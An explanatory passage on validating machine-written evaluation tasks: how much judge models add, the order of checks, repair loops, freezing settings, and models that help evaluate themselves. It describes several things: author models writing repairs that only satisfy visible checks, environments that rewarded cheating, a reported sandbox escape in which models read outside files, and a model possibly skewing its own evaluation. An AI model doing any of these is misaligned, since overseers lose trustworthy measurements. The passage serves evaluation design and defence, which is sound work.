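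A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still add little to them. If a student is right 90% of the time and a judge has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, the judge's verdicts are right 88% of the time. But ρ² is only 0.24, so adding the verdicts makes 100 human labels at most as useful as 132 labels alone. The judge makes more mistakes than the student, so its verdicts contain little information about which of the student's answers are wrong.

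In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor for pass-or-fail verdicts stayed below two, often well below, even for some students weaker than the judge. The only exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than solving. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the student, the maximum factor is four. A program that checks a Sudoku against the rules can do far better. If its TPR and TNR are both 99% and the student is right 60% of the time, the maximum factor is 24. The developer still has to label enough answers to find out whether the program is that accurate.

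The theorem also covers human judges. If the majority vote of crowd workers is right no more often than the student, using that vote can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

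## Putting the checks in order before any student is scored

Expert labels are the most expensive evidence about a task family, so nobody should spend them on a family that a script could have rejected. A sensible order is:

1. **Executable checks.** The verifier must fail a blank answer, pass a known-valid one in several formats, and satisfy any relation that the developer can prove for the task.
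2. **A second implementation.** A program written from the prompt alone, or an established solver, computes the answers again.
3. **Other models.** They solve sample items blind and compare the code with the prompt.
4. **People.** They review a random sample of the families that got this far, plus some that earlier steps flagged.
5. **The freeze.** The developer fixes the code, the items and the scoring rules.
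6. **Scoring.** Only now does a student see an item.

A short calculation supports putting cheap checks first. Suppose check A costs c_A per family and rejects a share r_A of them, and likewise for check B. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − r_A)c_B per family, because B only has to examine what A lets through. Comparing this with the reverse order, A should go first if

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B

If the executable checks cost one cent per family and reject 12% of families, each rejection costs about eight cents. If a panel of models costs a dollar per family and rejects 5%, each rejection costs $20. Human review costs far more. Experts in VeriContest needed seven minutes per problem, and at that rate reading 800 families takes 93 hours, while reading 60 takes seven hours.

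The one exception is that the developer should read about ten families by hand before the author model writes the other 790, because a misreading that affects a third of the families will almost certainly appear in at least one of those ten.

### Recording every rejection

For each rejection, the developer should log the version of the family, the check it failed, the input or answer that showed the fault, and what happened to the family next. The developer can then see when several rejections share a cause. In the VerifierBench audit, one faulty program accounted for 35 of the 45 discarded tasks, which the total alone would not show.

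The log also needs separate labels for faulty families, sound families that are too easy, and families that a check couldn't decide. He and colleagues kept 418 of about 800 families, or 52%, but the 48% they dropped may include sound families, because their difficulty filter also removes those that are too easy.

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) give a more detailed breakdown of what they discarded. They had GPT-5 write machine-learning research tasks for training agents, each with a starting program to improve and a script that scores the result. Of 1,000 topics, 86 had no valid dataset and 359 led to tasks that still didn't run properly after repeated debugging, which left 555.

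A task is accepted if it runs from start to finish and returns a finite score, so a script that returns the wrong score can pass. GPT-5 then attempted each accepted task up to 256 times and found no valid solution for 72 of them (13%). Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks reach the limits of GPT-5's ability. But some of the 72 may be broken rather than hard, because the acceptance test doesn't check whether the score is correct.

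### What three filters leave behind

Suppose an author model has written 800 families, of which 160 are faulty. The three automatic steps catch 60%, 50% and 50% of the faulty families that reach them, and they never reject a sound one. If their catches are independent, few faults remain. But suppose half of the faults are invisible to all three steps, as a missing rule would be if every program and model involved assumed it:

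| | Independent catches | Half the faults invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty families at the start | 160 | 160 |
| After the executable checks | 64 | 112 |
| After the second implementation | 32 | 96 |
| After the other models | 16 | 88 |
| All families that remain | 656 | 728 |
| Share that is faulty | 2.4% | 12.1% |

The developer can't tell from the log how many faults remain. When half the faults are undetectable, the three steps reject 48, 16 and 8 families. A batch with only 80 faulty families, all with detectable faults, would produce the same log but leave just eight faulty families, or 1.1%.

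A spot check of 60 randomly chosen families can distinguish the two columns. The chance that the sample includes no faulty family is 0.976⁶⁰, or 23%, if catches are independent, and 0.879⁶⁰, or 0.04%, if half the faults are invisible. The exact figures are slightly lower because a reviewer doesn't draw the same family twice. A clean sample therefore nearly rules out the worse case.

Finding a few faulty families in the sample doesn't show whether the checks catch faults independently, because the sample would contain 1.5 on average even if they did. If half the faults are invisible to the checks, it would contain about seven. The chance of finding four or more is about 6% in the first case and 94% in the second.

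Reviewers can miss some faults and still tell the two cases apart. If they notice 63% of faults, as people did when they labelled Dafny specifications, they have a 39% chance of reporting no faults in the better case and a 0.9% chance in the worse one. The method fails if the reviewers share the blind spot.

Real filters also reject sound families. If each step rejected 10% of the sound families that reached it, only 467 of the 640 would remain. The faulty share would then be 3.3% if the steps caught faults independently, and 15.9% if half the faults were invisible to them.

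### Repair or restart

Discarding every rejected family wastes work, so many pipelines try to repair them. He et al. allow one revision, while Cai et al. allow several. After each failed run in Cai et al.'s pipeline, GPT-5 either repairs the code using the error log or writes it again from only the task description and dataset, with the choice made at random.

According to Cai and colleagues, a pipeline that only repairs tends to get stuck on a flawed design, while one that only restarts throws away useful progress. An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Half of all drafts have a design that no repair can save. A draft with a workable design runs immediately 10% of the time, and each repair gets it running 60% of the time. Among tasks whose first draft fails, the following shares end up running:

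| | Within 5 more attempts | Within 10 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 47% | 47% |
| Always restart | 23% | 40% |
| Choose at random each time | 52% | 76% |

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, tested repairs on 500 simulated websites, such as shops and banks, that a language model had written for training agents. Before repair, the sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning they could be completed within a limited number of actions. Within three rounds of checks and repairs, the feasible share rose to 90.7%, and the full method reached 94.8%.

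These figures alone are weak evidence, because the loop stops only when it has found such a sequence for each task. It therefore helps that people also attempted the tasks:

| What checked the sites | Feasible tasks | Tasks that people completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One language model | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Majority of five model verdicts | 79.6% | 69.1% |
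| A general-purpose team of agents | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| The full method | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The rise in human success from 36.9% to 91.4% shows that the full method repairs real faults. Fixed rules, such as checks of links and data formats, raised feasibility by 4.6 points, but human success fell by 9.7 points. Zhang and colleagues note that such rules miss workflow faults that block a task. Some repairs may also have satisfied the rules but made the site harder to use.

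### Repairs that only satisfy the checks

The faulty grid solver that skips every path starting to the right fails the flipping check, because it returns 24 for the 4×4 sample and 27 for the flipped one. An author model that sees this failure can make it disappear in several ways:

- It can correct the index, which fixes the fault.
- It can add a special case that returns 24 for the flipped sample. The solver then passes on that grid but is still wrong on almost half of all others. Running the check on fresh random grids exposes this.
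- It can solve both versions of the grid and return the larger answer. Flipping now never changes the result, so this check passes on every grid. But the solver returns 27 for both samples and is wrong on every grid where the two answers differ.

Rerunning the known-valid answer of 24 exposes the solver that returns the larger number. A repaired family should therefore restart from the first step, not just rerun the check it failed.

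Let f be the chance that a repair really fixes the fault, and m the chance that a family that is still faulty passes all the checks. Among the repaired families that pass, the share still faulty is

(1 − f)m / ( f + (1 − f)m )

If the three steps in the earlier example catch faults independently, they let through 16 of 160 faulty families, so m is 10%. If f is 30%, then 19% of the repaired families that pass are still faulty. Repairing all 144 rejected families until they pass would therefore add 27 faulty ones and raise the share of accepted families that are faulty from 2.4% to 5.4%.

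An author model that can read the checks can write code to satisfy them, which raises m. If m rises to 50%, more than half of the repaired families are still faulty, and the overall share of faulty families is 11.7%, almost as high as if half the faults had been invisible from the start.

The developer should therefore keep some checks and their results hidden from the author model, and run those checks once, after all repairs. They should differ in kind from the visible checks, because new grids alone would not expose the solver that returns the larger answer. The human trials by Zhang and colleagues served this purpose for their websites.

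The developer has to discard a family that fails a held-back check, even if a repair could have saved it, because reporting the failure to the author model would make the check visible. If repaired families fail held-back checks much more often than families that never needed repair, many of the repairs probably addressed only the visible checks.

### Why the freeze matters

The freeze covers everything that can change a score, including the generator, the prompt template, the verifier, the items, software versions, time limits, the number of attempts and the treatment of crashes. It should also include a rule for handling faults found later. The provenance check then shows whether any file has changed.

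Dropping an obviously faulty item after scoring may seem harmless. But developers tend to look for faults where a result disappoints them, and then the results help to choose the test. Take 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty. Students A and B both solve 70% of the sound items and pass a random half of the faulty ones. A's developer reads through A's failures and removes the 50 faulty items found there:

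| Items scored | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Without the 50 faulty items that A failed | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| Without all 100 faulty items | 70.0% | 70.0% |

A now leads by 2.6 points even though the students are equally good and every removal was justified. A developer who finds a fault after scoring should check every item for it, including those that every student passed, then publish a new version and rescore everyone.

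The student's settings should also be frozen, for the same reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored 59.5% on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, at the highest effort setting, which Anthropic used throughout its results table. According to a footnote, the model scored 62.7% at the next setting down. That score would have moved it from third to first among the five models in the table.

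Changes between runs can also spoil a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an outside partner's test in which Fable 5.1 and the older Fable 5 read files outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The partner fixed the flaw that allowed this before testing Claude Opus 5, so there is no evidence of whether Opus 5 would have done the same.

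If a test depends on someone else's service, its results can change even when the developer's own code is frozen. The security company Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Claude models "without thinking", but its code didn't specify that setting, and a change in Anthropic's defaults had switched thinking on. In one of the company's coding tests, safety classifiers also redirected 95% of the answered requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, so the score mostly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. The frozen set-up should specify every setting, and the developer should log which model answered each request.

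A frozen evaluation also needs new checks from time to time. Anthropic found that about half of its training environments for computer use rewarded cheating or left room for it. Some showed a login screen without supplying a password and rewarded models that guessed one. Anthropic had looked for such loopholes, but the older models it used weren't capable enough to find some of them. It also hadn't rechecked older environments after improving its methods. A loophole in an evaluation can likewise go unnoticed until a stronger student finds it.

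### When the author model is also the student

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could use such access to influence how its own abilities are measured.

Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of this kind, and it had found no evidence of them in the model. But it warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

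The lack of evidence is less reassuring if some of the tests ran on infrastructure Opus 4.6 had helped debug. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model, so the argument isn't entirely circular.

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern deliberate interference, but a model can also distort its own score without intending to. When it takes the test, it may repeat the mistakes it made in labelling, which is the main source of self-bias. Debugging can add to the distortion because a fault that lowers the model's score is more likely to attract attention than one that raises it, with the same effect as when A's developer reads only A's failures.

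Faulty scores probably mattered less than usual in one part of the release decision, which was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Low benchmark scores would have made it easy to rule this out, but the model had roughly reached Anthropic's thresholds, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* credits Anthropic with unusual transparency but argues that the company acknowledged the circularity without resolving it.

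For the September 2026 card, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment section to Claude Mythos 5, which was not one of the models under assessment, along with access to many internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but listed some omissions. It also mentioned that the discovery of an evaluation bug had led to one correction during drafting. This safeguard is limited because Mythos 5 reviewed the text and some of its figures, not the evaluation code, and comes from the same company as the models under assessment.

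The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when it was told that Claude had written them, which is a reason to hide the student's identity from a judge model.

### Separating author, judge and student

Full separation means one model writes the evaluation, a model from another company judges it, and neither takes it. The training pipelines are far from this. He and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as author, judge and solver, and Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 to write, debug and attempt the tasks.

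It is hard to keep the models that write and check an evaluation separate from the students it scores, because the models that write the best evaluations are often the ones people most want to compare. An older model can write or check the evaluation instead, but it may miss loopholes that a stronger student will find. Anthropic reports that weaker models find more loopholes when given much more computing time and suitable instructions, so a developer can reduce this problem by spending more on computing.

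Another option is to use several author models and never score a student on its own families. Suppose k models each write the same number of families. Two students that are also authors can then be compared only on the families that the other k − 2 models wrote. If families count as independent observations, the error bars widen by a factor of √(k / (k − 2)):

| Author models | Families usable for each comparison | Error bars wider by |
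|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 73% |
| 5 | 60% | 29% |
| 10 | 80% | 12% |

A company testing an unreleased model may also be unwilling to send the model's answers to a competitor's judge. This matters less when a program gives the verdicts, because the outside model can finish its review before the student answers anything.

If the student has to help with its own evaluation, a person should read and approve every change it proposes to the verifier. The developer can also save several students' answers from a trial run on items that won't be in the final test, and score them before and after each change. A change that raises only the score of the student that proposed it needs a closer look, but it may still be right, for example if the old verifier rejected a valid format that only this student uses.
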